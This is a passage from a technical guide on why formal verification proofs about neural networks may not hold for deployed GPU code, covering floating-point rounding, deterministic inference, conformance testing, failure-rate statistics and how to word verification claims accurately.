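The outputs of two runs first differ where two candidates for the next word are almost tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

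Yuan and colleagues also measured the effect on test scores. They ran each model at temperature 0 in 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy, in percentage points, for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on two sets of mathematics problems. Bfloat16 is a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits, compared with 11 in float16.

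| Format | AIME'24 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 9.15 | 1.04 |
| float16 | 5.74 | 1.12 |
| float32 | 0 | 0.12 |

AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each answer is worth 3.3 points, which exaggerates the contrast between the columns. The variation is still large enough to reverse a comparison between two models. Float32 nearly removes it, but 0.12 remains on the larger set, so higher precision makes differences rarer without ruling them out.

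### Two definitions of soundness

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, define soundness separately for the network on paper and the network in use. The theoretical network f computes with exact real numbers. The deployed network runs in an environment E, which includes the number format and the order of operations. The environment may be partly random, so an input x can have several possible outputs. Call the set of these outputs F(x, E). If a verifier computes a set of bounds B for all inputs in a region X, then, in simplified notation, it is:

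- **theoretically sound** if f(x) always lies in B for every x in X
- **practically sound** for E if every output in F(x, E) lies in B for every x in X.

Szász and colleagues prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness for interval analysis and its variants, the methods that currently come with a proof of theoretical soundness. The sum of 2⁵³, 1 and 1 is a counterexample. Theoretical soundness requires only that the interval contain the exact result, which rounding outwards guarantees at each step. The interval can still miss the result that a computer returns when it adds the numbers in a different order, and one such case is enough to refute a claim about all environments.

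Methods that track symbolic expressions can fail in the same way. Such a method might simplify x + 1 + 1 to x + 2 before inserting the range of x. For x = 2⁵³ it obtains 2⁵³ + 2, which is correct for the theoretical network, but the deployed program adds the 1s separately and loses each one to rounding, so it returns 2⁵³. Tighter bounds on the exact value make this problem worse because they leave less room for the program's rounding errors.

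Interval arithmetic bounds the deployed network's results if it follows the same operations in the same order and number format. It rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, and rounding to nearest always gives a result between the two, so each number the program computes stays inside the corresponding interval. If the formats differ, the program's result can fall outside the interval. For example, a verifier that works in double precision computes 2²⁴ + 1 exactly and can return an interval containing only that number, while a float32 program returns 2²⁴.

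Following the same order is often impossible, because the library may not document it or may change it with the batch size. Checking every order is impractical because three numbers can be grouped for addition in three ways, but ten can be grouped in 34,459,425 ways, and one entry of a matrix product can be a sum of thousands. Szász and colleagues therefore argue that practical soundness is much harder to compute.

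Szász and colleagues tested several well-known verifiers on networks built to behave differently in deployment than during verification, and misled every verifier. Like Murray's tests of altered classifiers, this result shows what an adversary can do but does not measure how often ordinary networks are affected.

Some tools are not even theoretically sound. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, presented in July 2026, Tsao and Talbot ran four verifiers on nine small problems from a competition. With their built-in counterexample searches switched off, α,β-CROWN and the GPU version of PyRAT each declared two networks safe even though counterexamples exist. PyRAT's CPU version rounds outwards, but its GPU version relies on PyTorch, which cannot control the rounding direction. Tsao and Talbot attribute the errors to rounding, although their experiment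 did not isolate the cause.

Their own tool, JET, rounds outwards on a GPU. It made no errors but settled only two of the nine problems within five minutes. JET also bounds the theoretical network, so a correct answer from it would still need an allowance for the deployed network's rounding.

### Making the result repeatable

One remedy is to remove the variation, which requires the operator to fix the library versions, the hardware and the order of operations. Yuan and colleagues warn that results can differ even with PyTorch's option for deterministic algorithms turned on.

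A repeatable result can still fall outside a verifier's bounds. A program that always adds the 1s one at a time returns 2⁵³ on every run, and that value lies outside the interval computed for the other order. Determinism reduces the set F(x, E) to a single output, which a verifier can then aim to cover and a tester can reproduce.

The simplest way to fix the order is to process one request at a time, but this wastes most of a GPU's capacity. Thinking Machines Lab instead wrote batch-invariant GPU kernels, which use the same order for a request whatever else is in the batch. All 1,000 answers about Feynman then came out identical. The price is speed, since the fastest way to divide the work depends on how much of it there is:

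| Measured by | What they measured | Usual | Batch-invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Time for 1,000 requests, 8-billion-parameter model | 26 s | 42 s |
| Gond and colleagues | Tokens per second with 11 requests | 931 | 415 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Time to generate one token for each of 32 requests | 19.4 ms | 88.4 ms |

Thinking Machines Lab's first version took 55 seconds. On larger jobs, Gond and colleagues found that the deterministic mode of SGLang, the serving engine from the previous section, processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74% in another engine, vLLM. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab's later version reduces throughput by 61.5%, but that figure is the increase in running time, from 26 to 42 seconds, which corresponds to a 38% drop in throughput.

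Two newer systems lose less speed by keeping most of the fast GPU kernels. They rely on a weaker property called position invariance, which means that a request gets the same result wherever it sits in the batch, as long as the batch size is fixed.

Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, processes each prompt alone and then generates tokens in batches of a fixed size, filling empty places with dummy tokens. It also switches off one optimisation in attention and adds the results from different GPUs in a fixed order. Generating a token for each of 32 requests took 32.6 milliseconds, so most of the slowdown disappeared. The method suits a busy server, because with only one active request it was slower than batch-invariant kernels when the batch size was above 64.

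Zhao and colleagues prove that other requests cannot change an answer, but the proof assumes that the GPU kernels are position-invariant, an assumption based on tests. Their own test of the complete system used only 32 prompts and at most eight output tokens for each of three models, and all the results matched exactly.

Gond and colleagues' system, LLM-42, generates tokens in the usual way and then recomputes them in groups of fixed size. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, takes the recomputed token at that point and continues from there. It does this extra work only for requests that require deterministic output. When one of 11 requests required it, the server produced 911 tokens per second, compared with 415 in SGLang's deterministic mode. When every request required it, the system discarded and regenerated up to 11% of the tokens. The paper calls the recomputation "verification",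 but it only checks that a result is repeatable and proves nothing about the network's behaviour.

### Bounds that hold for every order

The alternative is to let the order vary and allow for the largest error that any order can cause. For a sum of n numbers, a standard bound is

|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u) · Σ|xᵢ|,

where u is again the relative rounding error of one operation. It holds for every order because no number passes through more than n − 1 additions. For 2⁵³, 1 and 1 in double precision, the bound is just over 2, and adding the 1s one at a time causes an error of exactly 2.

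The allowance for rounding error grows with the number of terms in the sum. For 4,096 terms in float32, it is about 0.00024 times the sum of their absolute values. If a program kept the running total in bfloat16, (n − 1)u would be about 16, and the formula would give no useful bound.

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses bounds of this kind to check whether a rented GPU ran the agreed model. For each operation, the method computes the largest difference that rounding could cause, whatever order the library used. In transformers run on four types of GPU, the observed differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than these worst-case bounds. A dishonest provider could use this gap to change the result without exceeding the bounds. On an 8-billion-parameter model, deliberate changes of this kind altered the outcome in up to 2.4% of attempts.

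Limits based on the observed differences stopped every attack that Yao and colleagues tried and raised no false alarms. But these limits come from measurements on particular GPUs, so they cannot replace the worst-case limits in a proof. The system also avoids adding up worst-case limits over a whole network. When two parties disagree about a result, it narrows the dispute to a single operation and checks only that one. A claim about the final output still needs a calculation like Murray's, which carries the errors through all the layers.

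### Integer and fixed-point arithmetic

Integer addition is exact as long as the result fits, so the order of the additions doesn't matter. The product of two signed 8-bit integers is at most 16,384 in size, so a signed 32-bit total can hold the sum of at least 131,071 such products, far more than most layers need.

If an integer total can overflow, the result depends on how the program handles overflow. Suppose a program uses signed 8-bit totals and replaces anything above 127 with 127. Then (100 + 100) − 100 gives 27, while 100 + (100 − 100) gives 100. A proof about the integer version of a network has to show that such overflow cannot happen or follow the program's exact order of operations.

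Mistry, Saha and Biswas, in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, verify networks for processors that have only integer arithmetic. They describe the network's operations bit by bit as an optimisation problem with whole-number variables, which brings the formal model much closer to the deployed code. However, the result then depends on the solver being correct, and common solvers use floating-point arithmetic. Tsao and Talbot give an example, unrelated to neural networks, in which the widely used solver Gurobi returned values just outside the intervals guaranteed to contain the solution.

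The controllers in the section on Lipschitz certificates used fixed-point arithmetic, which has the same advantage for addition. Multiplication produces extra digits, so the program must round at specified places, and a narrow range or coarse step can reduce accuracy. Many quantised language models get only part of the benefit because they multiply matrices in integers but compute softmax and normalisation in floating point, where the order of operations matters.

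### What to state about the environment

Yao and colleagues' system records the device type, the versions of the GPU kernels and the number formats with every result. Zhao and colleagues promise identical answers only for the same weights, sampling settings, hardware, software and division of work between GPUs, and explicitly exclude changes to any of the last three. A claim about a deployed component needs similar detail:

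- **Hardware:** the exact chip, the number of chips and how they share the work.
- **Software:** the versions of the serving engine, the mathematical libraries, the compiler and the driver, with any settings that select an algorithm.
- **Number formats:** the formats of the weights, the intermediate results and the running totals, which can all differ, together with the rounding rule and the treatment of overflow and very small numbers.
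- **Order of operations:** either the order that the proof or certificate assumes and the reason the program follows it, or a statement that the bound holds for every order. Fused operations belong here too.
- **Load:** the permitted batch sizes, the way the engine divides long prompts and caches, and whether other requests can affect the result.
- **Randomness:** how the program generates and assigns random numbers, if it samples tokens or uses dithered rounding.

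## Testing what the proof leaves open

A proof about a network component covers only the formal model, and usually only tests provide evidence that the GPU kernel matches that model. A conformance test either compares the deployed code with a reference on chosen inputs or checks whether the code satisfies an assumption of the theorem.

Passing a test is evidence only against the faults that the test could detect. The fault that made Wei and colleagues' program replace keys with zeros went undetected in a first test in a live server. That test checked only whether the code crashed, and the code moved 1.4 gibibytes of data in 2,015 calls without crashing. Comparing a single restored key with the original would have exposed the fault.

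### Comparing results entry by entry

Averages can hide failures, as they did when the unsound formula for total variation passed 32,256 checks. Suppose nine queries have a true total variation of 0.01 and a bound of 0.05. The tenth is the two-token counterexample, with a true value of 0.0498 and a bound of 0.0064. The average true value is 0.014 and the average bound is 0.046, so the batch passes. Comparing each query with its own bound reveals the violation.

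The same applies to the numbers inside a tensor. Wei and colleagues compared 262,144 stored integers from their GPU kernel with those from a reference program on an ordinary processor, and one differed. The test allowed a difference only where the value being rounded fell exactly halfway between two integers, since rounding either way then keeps the error within s/2. This rule is better than allowing a small percentage of mismatches because it accepts only those within the theorem's error bound. The attention outputs differed by at most 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ and the certificates by at most 8.9 × 10⁻⁸.

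The permitted difference should come from an error analysis where possible. For a dot product of 128 terms in float32, added in any order, the rounding error is at most about 128u, or 7.6 × 10⁻⁶, times the sum of the absolute values of the products. If the reference also uses float32, the two results can differ by up to twice as much.

A fixed absolute tolerance is riskier. With 8,192 tokens, the average attention weight is about 0.00012. A test that accepts differences of up to 0.001 would pass a GPU kernel that gave zero weight to a token that should receive the average weight.

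Test inputs have to reach the parts of the code that can fail. For the version inside SGLang, Wei and colleagues scattered the tokens across the cache in random order and split the text into eight parts, so the test covered both the memory lookup and the merging of partial results. The certificates matched the reference to within a relative error of about 5 × 10⁻⁶. With the certificate code switched off, the output matched the original SGLang kernel bit for bit, so the patch had not changed ordinary serving.

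Checking only that the guarantee holds can be a much weaker test than checking the certificates against a reference. In one set of 56 comparisons, the true total variation was between about 0.001 and 0.01, while the certificates were between 0.119 and 0.170, so the guarantee held every time. A faulty GPU kernel that returned a tenth of the correct certificate would probably have passed all 56 comparisons too, but a check against the reference would have caught the fault immediately.

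### References that do not share the same mistake

When two float32 programs disagree, comparing both with a reference computed to many more digits shows which is more accurate. The reference should start from the same stored integers and scales as the GPU kernel. If it starts from the original keys, the difference between its output and the kernel's also includes the quantisation error. That error was about 1% of the output in one of Wei and colleagues' tests, large enough to hide an arithmetic fault thousands of times smaller.

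Higher precision does not help if the reference contains the wrong formula. Wei and colleagues therefore use four implementations of the certificate: the GPU kernel, a PyTorch version, a version with 50-digit arithmetic, and one written from the theorem alone, without looking at the other code. One author wrote the first three using the same formula, so they could all reflect the same misunderstanding. Wei and colleagues report that all four agree to 40 digits, but this can only be true of versions that use high-precision arithmetic, since float32 holds about seven digits.

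Separately written programs are less likely to share mistakes, but they still can. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer to a test program. They contrast this with Knight and Leveson's experiment, in which separately written programs shared a substantial number of errors. An implementation written from the theorem also repeats any error in the theorem, such as a missing mask.

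Another independent reference is a second compiler. Koonce's *Lean 4 → MLIR → GPU* can turn one network description in Lean into a program by two routes. The first generates StableHLO, which the compiler IREE translates for the GPU. The other generates Python code for JAX, which has its own compiler and computes gradients automatically. The table shows the differences at the first training step:

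| Comparison | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| JAX route and StableHLO route | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| StableHLO route on AMD and Nvidia GPUs | 0 | 0 |
| JAX on a processor and on an Nvidia GPU | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ |

The outputs of the two routes differ no more than JAX's own outputs differ across hardware. The differences are larger for the convolutional network because it adds up around 100,000 numbers at a time, and the compilers group the additions differently. The zeros in the second row are weaker evidence that the code generator is correct, because it produced the programs for both GPUs, and a mistake in it could affect both outputs equally and leave no difference.

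The loss at the first step does not depend on the gradients, so Koonce tests the gradients separately. Nine small networks each exercise one type of layer, and the test compares the loss at the second step, after one update. The differences range from 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. For a loss of about 2.3, the usual starting value with ten classes, the largest difference is about 500 units in the last binary place, although all nine are described on the project page as within one or two. Koonce links this largest difference to ties in a layer that picks the largest of several values.

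These tests exposed a bug in how the program chose initial weights for transformer networks, as well as a crash in software for AMD GPUs. They could still miss a mistake in the shared network description, because it would affect both routes equally. They could also miss an error in a few gradients, because a single loss value summarizes the whole network and might change too little to notice.

### Testing each assumption directly

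A reviewer can list the assumptions in the formal statement and ask for a test of each. Wei and colleagues did this for the assumptions behind dithered rounding:

| Assumption | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No stored number is off by more than s/2 | Measure every error, using the scale that the reading code uses | 1,639 violations in an early version, none in the final one |
| No value leaves the storage range | Count clipped values, apart from the extreme entries kept in 16-bit format | None |
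| Reading and writing use the same random offsets | Compare both programs' offsets bit by bit | An early mismatch, then exact agreement |
| Each entry has its own random stream | Check that no two entries share an identifier | No duplicates |
| Scheduling does not change the offsets | Replay the recorded GPU program five times, interleaved | Identical results |

These tests are more informative than a test of the final answer, because a broken assumption often leaves the answer looking normal. In the final version, the largest rounding error was exactly s/2. The test would have failed with any smaller allowance, so it would also detect a slightly larger error.

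Some assumptions have no direct test. For example, inspecting outputs cannot establish that a query is independent of the random offsets in the cache. The best available test is to create conditions in which the assumption might fail and look for violations of the proof's conclusion.

### Searching for violations

Ordinary inputs rarely come close to a bound, so a tester should look for inputs that do. Wei and colleagues ran 500,000 trials on the replacement formula with extreme patterns of positive and negative errors, sharply peaked and nearly flat attention weights, and large error limits. They found no violation. They also made the two-token counterexample a permanent test, so that a later edit cannot bring back the old mistake unnoticed. Lean has since checked the formula in real arithmetic, so the trials are no longer needed as evidence for it there, but they still test whether the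 program contains the formula that Lean checked.

The most useful number to record is the largest ratio of the actual error to the bound. A search can then change the input step by step to push this ratio towards 1, much as Murray's searches moved images towards the places where rounding decides the prediction. A count of passes doesn't show how close the error came to the bound. A million passes with a largest ratio of 0.01 may only mean that the test never came near a difficult case.

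To test whether queries and offsets are independent, Wei and colleagues let a 7-billion-parameter model generate 64 tokens freely in each of 1,000 requests. At every step, they ran a parallel calculation with exact keys to get the true total variation for each layer and head. It never exceeded 53.6% of the bound, so no certificate was violated.

They also confirmed that the risky condition had occurred. In 62.9% of the runs, the generated text diverged from the uncompressed model's text, typically around the 22nd token. If the texts had always matched, the quantisation errors would never have changed which token was chosen, and the test would have revealed little about free generation. A control group of 1,000 requests with fixed text also had no violations.

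The test ignored any excess below 10⁻⁹. Without this tolerance, rounding in the test's own double-precision arithmetic would have produced apparent violations, none larger than 1.8 × 10⁻¹³. Such a tolerance is reasonable if the researchers state it and it is tiny compared with the threshold, which was 0.2 here.

### What zero failures can establish

Suppose each run fails independently with probability p. The chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest p that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so

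upper limit on p ≈ 3/n.

This is called the rule of three. With 200 clean runs the limit is 1.5%, and with 1,000 it is 0.3%.

Both figures come from Wei and colleagues, whose certificates allow a failure probability of 1% per request. The 200 runs are consistent with that limit but do not confirm it, since a true rate of 1.4% would also fit. Confirming a rate below 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure.

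What counts as a run depends on how the researchers chose the samples:

| Unit counted | Number without a violation | Upper limit | What the limit describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of random offsets for one text | 200 | 1.5% | New offsets for that text |
| Freely generated requests: 50 prompts with 20 sets of offsets each | 1,000 | 0.3% | New offsets for those prompts, on average |
| Prompts in the same experiment | 50 | 6% | Similar new prompts that would reliably cause a failure |

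The last row matters if failures depend mainly on the text. Repeating a harmless prompt 20 times tests more random offsets but no other prompts. None of the limits applies to a different model, a much longer text or an attacker who chooses the prompt.

Together, the free and fixed-text runs covered 100,352,000 cells (2,000 requests × 28 layers × 28 heads × 64 steps), where a cell is one attention head in one layer at one step. The cells are not independent trials, so they do not support the failure rate below 3 × 10⁻⁸ that the rule of three would give. Cells from one request share a prompt and a set of offsets, several heads read the same stored keys, and each step reads almost the same cache as the step before.

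Suppose one request in 500 violated the bound in all 50,176 of its cells. In the long run, one cell in 500 would violate the bound. Yet the chance that 1,000 requests would include no such request is 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 13.5%, and all of their roughly 50 million cells would then pass. Wei and colleagues correctly apply the rule to requests rather than cells.

In an even simpler test, Basu and colleagues used a program to compare the actual error for every pruned matrix with the bound that Lean had checked. They found no violations in 14,040 comparisons on GPT-2 Small, 1,744,896 on Qwen3.5-2B and 2,899,968 on Mistral-7B. The bound holds for every matrix and every input in exact arithmetic, so a violation could only have come from rounding or a mistake in the program. Basu and colleagues therefore call the check an implementation sanity test, not an empirical discovery.

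Wei and colleagues tested an assumption that might fail, so their 1,000 requests provide some evidence about it. The 4.7 million matrix comparisons add no evidence for the theorem, which was already proved, and they cannot detect every programming mistake. For example, GPT-2's weight file stores its matrices transposed, and the program has to transpose them back. If the program skipped this step for a square matrix, it would compute with the wrong network, but the pruning bound would still hold for the transposed matrix. Comparing the program's outputs with those of the original network would reveal the mistake.

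### Checks that run in production

Tests before deployment cover a sample of requests on one version of the software. After deployment, the server can keep checking for clipped values, invalid scales and results that are not numbers, and record its certificates. In one run, Wei and colleagues' server produced 249,312 certificates, 81.2% of them below the threshold of 0.2. An operator can use such a log to see how often the guarantee applies and whether it applies less often after an update.

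The log does not establish that the certificates are correct. To check them, the operator must keep the exact keys for some requests and recompute the attention weights. If the operator checks 3,000 randomly selected requests and finds no violations, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.1% on the violation rate for traffic during that period.

Such a check needs to handle infinity and NaN ("not a number") carefully. When a certificate exceeds the range of float32, it becomes infinity. Wei and colleagues count it as above the threshold, which is sound because infinity is a true but useless upper bound. NaN is more dangerous because a "greater than" comparison with it is always false, so a program that raises an alarm only when the certificate is greater than 0.2 would treat NaN as safe.

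Monitoring also takes time. An early version copied a value from the GPU at every layer, which reduced throughput from about 560 to 410 tokens per second. After Wei and colleagues switched to collecting the results on the GPU and recording a sample, the overhead fell to 1.2%. Logging still does not work with CUDA graphs, a feature that speeds up serving by replaying a recorded sequence of GPU operations. Operators must turn this feature off to use logging, so the monitored server is not quite the same program as the unmonitored one.

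### Where testers found bugs in verified software

Two older studies tested software that already had machine-checked proofs. They are among the best evidence on where faults remain.

Yang and colleagues wrote Csmith, a program that generates random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, compared the results, and investigated any compiler whose result differed from the majority. Over three years, they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers. All the compilers crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

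One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers had proved most of its translation steps correct. The testers found six wrong-code bugs in its unverified front end, which prepares the source code for the verified steps. In one case, a program compared −1 with a value that could only be 0 or 1, and the compiled version wrongly treated −1 as the larger number. Two more bugs came from the formal model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a size limit on a number in an instruction. The assembler, which runs later, rejected the faulty instructions. The testers also found a few crashes.

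Csmith found no errors in CompCert's verified optimisation steps, although it found bugs in the optimisation steps of every other compiler. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code bugs, after about six years of processor time. These results do not cover numerical code, because Csmith did not generate floating-point operations.

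Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that keep data consistent across several servers. They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code between the verified part and the network or disk | 11 | Chapar assumed reliable delivery, but the network could duplicate or lose messages |
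| Specification | 2 | An assertion in a Chapar example was always true |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

The researchers searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol bugs. A year of bug reports from four unverified systems contained 12 protocol bugs. The two totals are not directly comparable, because the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users.

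One bug in the first row was in code generated from a verified function. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function used up the memory available for nested calls and crashed. The proof covered the function's result but not its memory use.

The build-tool bug could make IronFleet accept any program, including one that asserted a false statement. A simple precaution is to submit a false statement and confirm that the tools reject it, as Guo did in Lean. Fonseca and colleagues also changed seven lines of IronFleet so that it no longer removed duplicate requests. The altered program still passed verification, which showed that the specification did not require duplicates to be removed. IronFleet's developers replied that their definition of correctness did not include this requirement. A reviewer can test a formal model of attention in the same way, by deleting the mask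 and checking which theorems still hold.

Fonseca and colleagues then built tests of the assumptions. Some run the unverified code on its own. Others simulate a difficult environment by duplicating messages, interrupting disk writes and returning operating system errors. The tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs. The faults in Wei and colleagues' program, such as mismatched scales and memory that was never filled, were also in code around the formula, where such tests are most useful.

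*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a similar recent case, in which random tests of a compression library verified in Lean exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the support code that compiled Lean programs use. Bowne and Spindler (2026), in *Infosec Decoded Season 6 #27*, report that the search took 105 million executions and found two bugs, both outside the verified code. The compiled Lean programs that check certificates in TorchLean also depend on the runtime being correct.

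## Judging and wording a verification claim

A reviewer who has the paper, the Lean project and the test results can usually judge a verification claim in an afternoon. The table starts with the questions that take the least work. The reviewer can answer those about the statement, scope, axioms and usefulness with only the paper, the project and a calculator, and the answers often reveal an overstatement before anyone opens the GPU code.

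| Question | Evidence to request | Sign of overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| **Statement:** what does the theorem conclude, and under which assumptions? | The output of `#check` and every definition it uses | The abstract mentions something that the theorem does not |
| **Scope:** does it cover one operation, a layer or the whole model? | The name of the largest component that the theorem covers | "The model" in the abstract, one function in the theorem |
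| **Axioms:** what does the proof take on trust? | The output of `#print axioms` from a fresh build | A count of theorems, or "zero `sorry`" and nothing more |
| **Usefulness:** how large is the bound at the deployed settings? | The bound computed with the real step sizes, text lengths and layer sizes | A formula without numbers, or numbers from a toy example |
| **Object:** what connects the formal model to the deployed code? | The exact version of the code, and the proof, generator or test that links it to the model | One name for both, with no evidence that they match |
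| **Assumptions:** is each one proved, tested or assumed? | A list with a status for each | "Mild assumptions", or a list of axioms in place of assumptions |
| **Arithmetic:** which number formats does the code use? | The format of every stored number and running total, and an allowance for rounding | A theorem about real numbers cited for 16-bit code |
| **Environment:** on which hardware and software, and under what load? | Chip, library versions, batch sizes and order of additions | Tests with one request at a time for a server that handles many |

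The question of whether the bound is useful comes before the questions about code because the calculation takes minutes. Tracing a GPU kernel can take hours and is pointless if the bound is vacuous.

In the list of assumptions, "proved" should mean that a proof checker has accepted a proof, and "tested" should mean that someone ran a test that could have failed. Everything else is assumed. A proof that exists only on paper should be labeled that way, because readers will otherwise think Lean checked it.

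Tools such as LeanTrail can suggest which theorem to read first. Mickus and Petkevičius's checklist records what each passed check does *not* guarantee, a practice worth copying.

### An invented audit

The paper, code and numbers in this example are invented. The abstract claims: "We formally verify that our 8-bit attention preserves model outputs." The authors supply a Lean project, a GPU kernel that stores keys and values in 8 bits, and test results for a language model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads. Their main theorem is:

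```lean
theorem attention_preserved {n : ℕ} (z e : Fin n → ℝ) (c : ℝ)
    (hc : 0 ≤ c) (he : ∀ t, |e t| ≤ c) :
    tv (softmax z) (softmax (z + e)) ≤ (Real.exp (2 * c) - 1) / 2
```

Here `z` holds the exact attention scores of n tokens, `e` holds the errors in those scores, and `tv` is the total variation.

The theorem is true. It is the bound ½(A² − 1) from the section on attention, with the same error limit c for every token. But it is about attention weights, while the claim in the abstract is about model outputs. It also allows the weights to change, which a reader wouldn't expect from the word "preserves". It includes neither the 8-bit format nor the stored values.

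Its scope is one query in one head. The model has 1,024 heads, and the project has no theorem that combines them.

`#print axioms` lists only Lean's three standard axioms, and none of the project's 41 theorems contains `sorry`. But everything about quantisation is in the assumption `he`, which the command does not report.

To find the size of the bound, the reviewer needs c. Rounding with step s moves each entry of a key by at most s/2, so the error in a score is at most

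c = (s/2) · Σ|qᵢ| / √d,

where the qᵢ are the entries of the query and d is 128. The paper's example has s = 0.01 and a query whose absolute values add up to 320. This gives c = 0.141 and a bound of 0.163, which looks respectable. In the deployed model, though, some key entries reach 6.35. Covering that range with integers up to 127 requires a step of 0.05. For the same query, c is then 0.707 and the bound is 1.56, which is vacuous.

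The authors could fix this with a better theorem. As the section on attention explained, the total variation is at most tanh(c/2) when all the errors have the same limit, which gives 0.34 for c = 0.707. Their Lean project does not contain this bound, so they cannot yet call it checked.

A test links the theorem to the program. On 1,000 random inputs of 512 tokens, the GPU kernel's outputs differed by at most 0.002 from those of a PyTorch program that read the same stored integers. The server accepts texts of 8,192 tokens, which the kernel splits into more blocks, but no test covers that length.

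The reviewer then asks about each assumption:

| Assumption | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Every score error is at most c | Proved on paper | Half a page in an appendix, starting from the s/2 limit |
| Every stored key entry is within s/2 of the original | Tested | No violations on 200 prompts, measured with the 32-bit scale |
| No key entry leaves the 8-bit range | Tested | No clipping on the same 200 prompts |
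| Writing and reading use the same scale | Assumed | The code writes with a 32-bit scale and reads with a 16-bit copy |
| The GPU kernel computes attention from the stored numbers | Tested | The 1,000 random inputs |

The assumption about the scale is false. Wei and colleagues found this mistake in their own program. It can add 0.062 s to an error, so the limit c could rise from 0.707 to about 0.795. The test of the s/2 limit missed the problem because it used the 32-bit scale, which the reading code never receives.

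The paper makes no allowance for rounding in the attention calculation, but this gap is small for the scores. The kernel sums the 128 products in float32. Their absolute values total at most 320 × 6.35 = 2,032, so rounding changes the score by at most about 0.0014, compared with a c of 0.707. The softmax and the final average need allowances too. The authors should state these figures, but a reviewer should not reject the work for omitting them.

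The tests ran on a single H100 GPU with one request at a time, and the paper lists no library versions. The production server handles up to 64 requests at once, which can change the order of additions.

Finally, the authors compared complete answers at temperature 0. The 8-bit model gave the same answer as the 16-bit model for 188 of 200 prompts, and the other 12 contradict the abstract. Some of those 12 answers may differ because the two GPU kernels add numbers in a different order, not because of 8-bit storage. A control run with 16-bit keys in the new kernel would separate the two causes.

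The evidence supports this sentence:

> Lean has checked a bound, in exact arithmetic, on how much score errors can shift one head's attention weights. The bound is vacuous at our deployed settings. At those settings, the 8-bit model gave unchanged answers to 188 of 200 test prompts on one GPU.

### Accurate wording for common claims

"Verified" covers claims of very different strength. Andronick's *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* compares verified systems by the strength of the proved property and the distance between the formal model and the real world. A proof that a program never divides by zero is far weaker than a proof that all its behaviour matches a specification, but a program with either proof can be called "verified".

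The pairs below show how to give a reader both pieces of information. The numbers are invented.

| Overstated | Accurate |
|---|---|
| "Our attention kernel is verified." | "Lean has checked that the block-by-block formula equals ordinary attention in exact arithmetic. We tested the GPU kernel against this formula on 10,000 inputs." |
| "Zero `sorry`: the method is fully proved." | "The main theorem has a complete proof from Lean's standard axioms. It assumes that no value leaves the 8-bit range, which we tested but did not prove." |
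| "No violations observed in 50 million checks." | "None of 1,000 independent requests violated the bound. At 95% confidence, the rate for similar requests is below 0.3%." |
| "The classifier is provably robust." | "For 95% of test images, no change of Euclidean length up to 0.3 alters the prediction in exact arithmetic. We have not bounded the effect of float32 rounding." |
| "Certified compression." | "The bound was below our threshold of 0.2 at 60% of attention steps. The other steps have no guarantee at that threshold." |
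| "Verified deterministic inference." | "Repeated runs gave identical tokens on this hardware and software. We proved nothing about whether the tokens are correct." |

Authors can test a draft by replacing "verified" with the name of the checker and what it accepted. To complete "Lean accepted a proof that…", they have to state a theorem, and to complete "our test compared…", they have to name two programs. If no completed sentence supports the original claim, the claim is too broad.

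Labels for numbers need the same care. Wei and colleagues call their system "certified" only when its threshold is below 1. At higher thresholds they use "risk-ranked", so someone who reads only the label knows which kind of result it is.

### How seL4 words its claims

The seL4 microkernel offers a well-developed model for such wording. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls memory and keeps programs apart, and is unrelated to GPU kernels. The developers of seL4 have proved that its C code behaves as its specification requires, and on some platforms the proof extends to the binary code that the processor runs.

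The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Trademark Guidelines* treat inaccurate verification claims as misuse of the seL4 name. A company may write that its product "is built on the formally verified seL4 microkernel" only if the product uses a verified configuration. It may not advertise an "enhanced seL4 with feature X", because readers would assume that the name and the proofs cover the modified code. A team that retunes a GPU kernel after a proof or a test campaign faces a similar temptation to claim that the earlier results cover the changed code.

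The properties that have been proved for the seL4 microkernel depend on its configuration. According to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, the version for one ARMv7 board, the Sabre Lite, has proofs of functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality, binary correctness and system initialisation. The versions for another ARMv7 board, the IMX8MM-EVK, and for 64-bit Intel-type processors have proofs only of functional correctness, and the Intel-type proof leaves out a faster route through the code. None of the proofs covers debugging interfaces or the microkernel's start-up.

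The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains:

- **Assembly code.** The proof assumes that about 340 lines of hand-written ARM assembly, and a similar amount on other processors, are correct.
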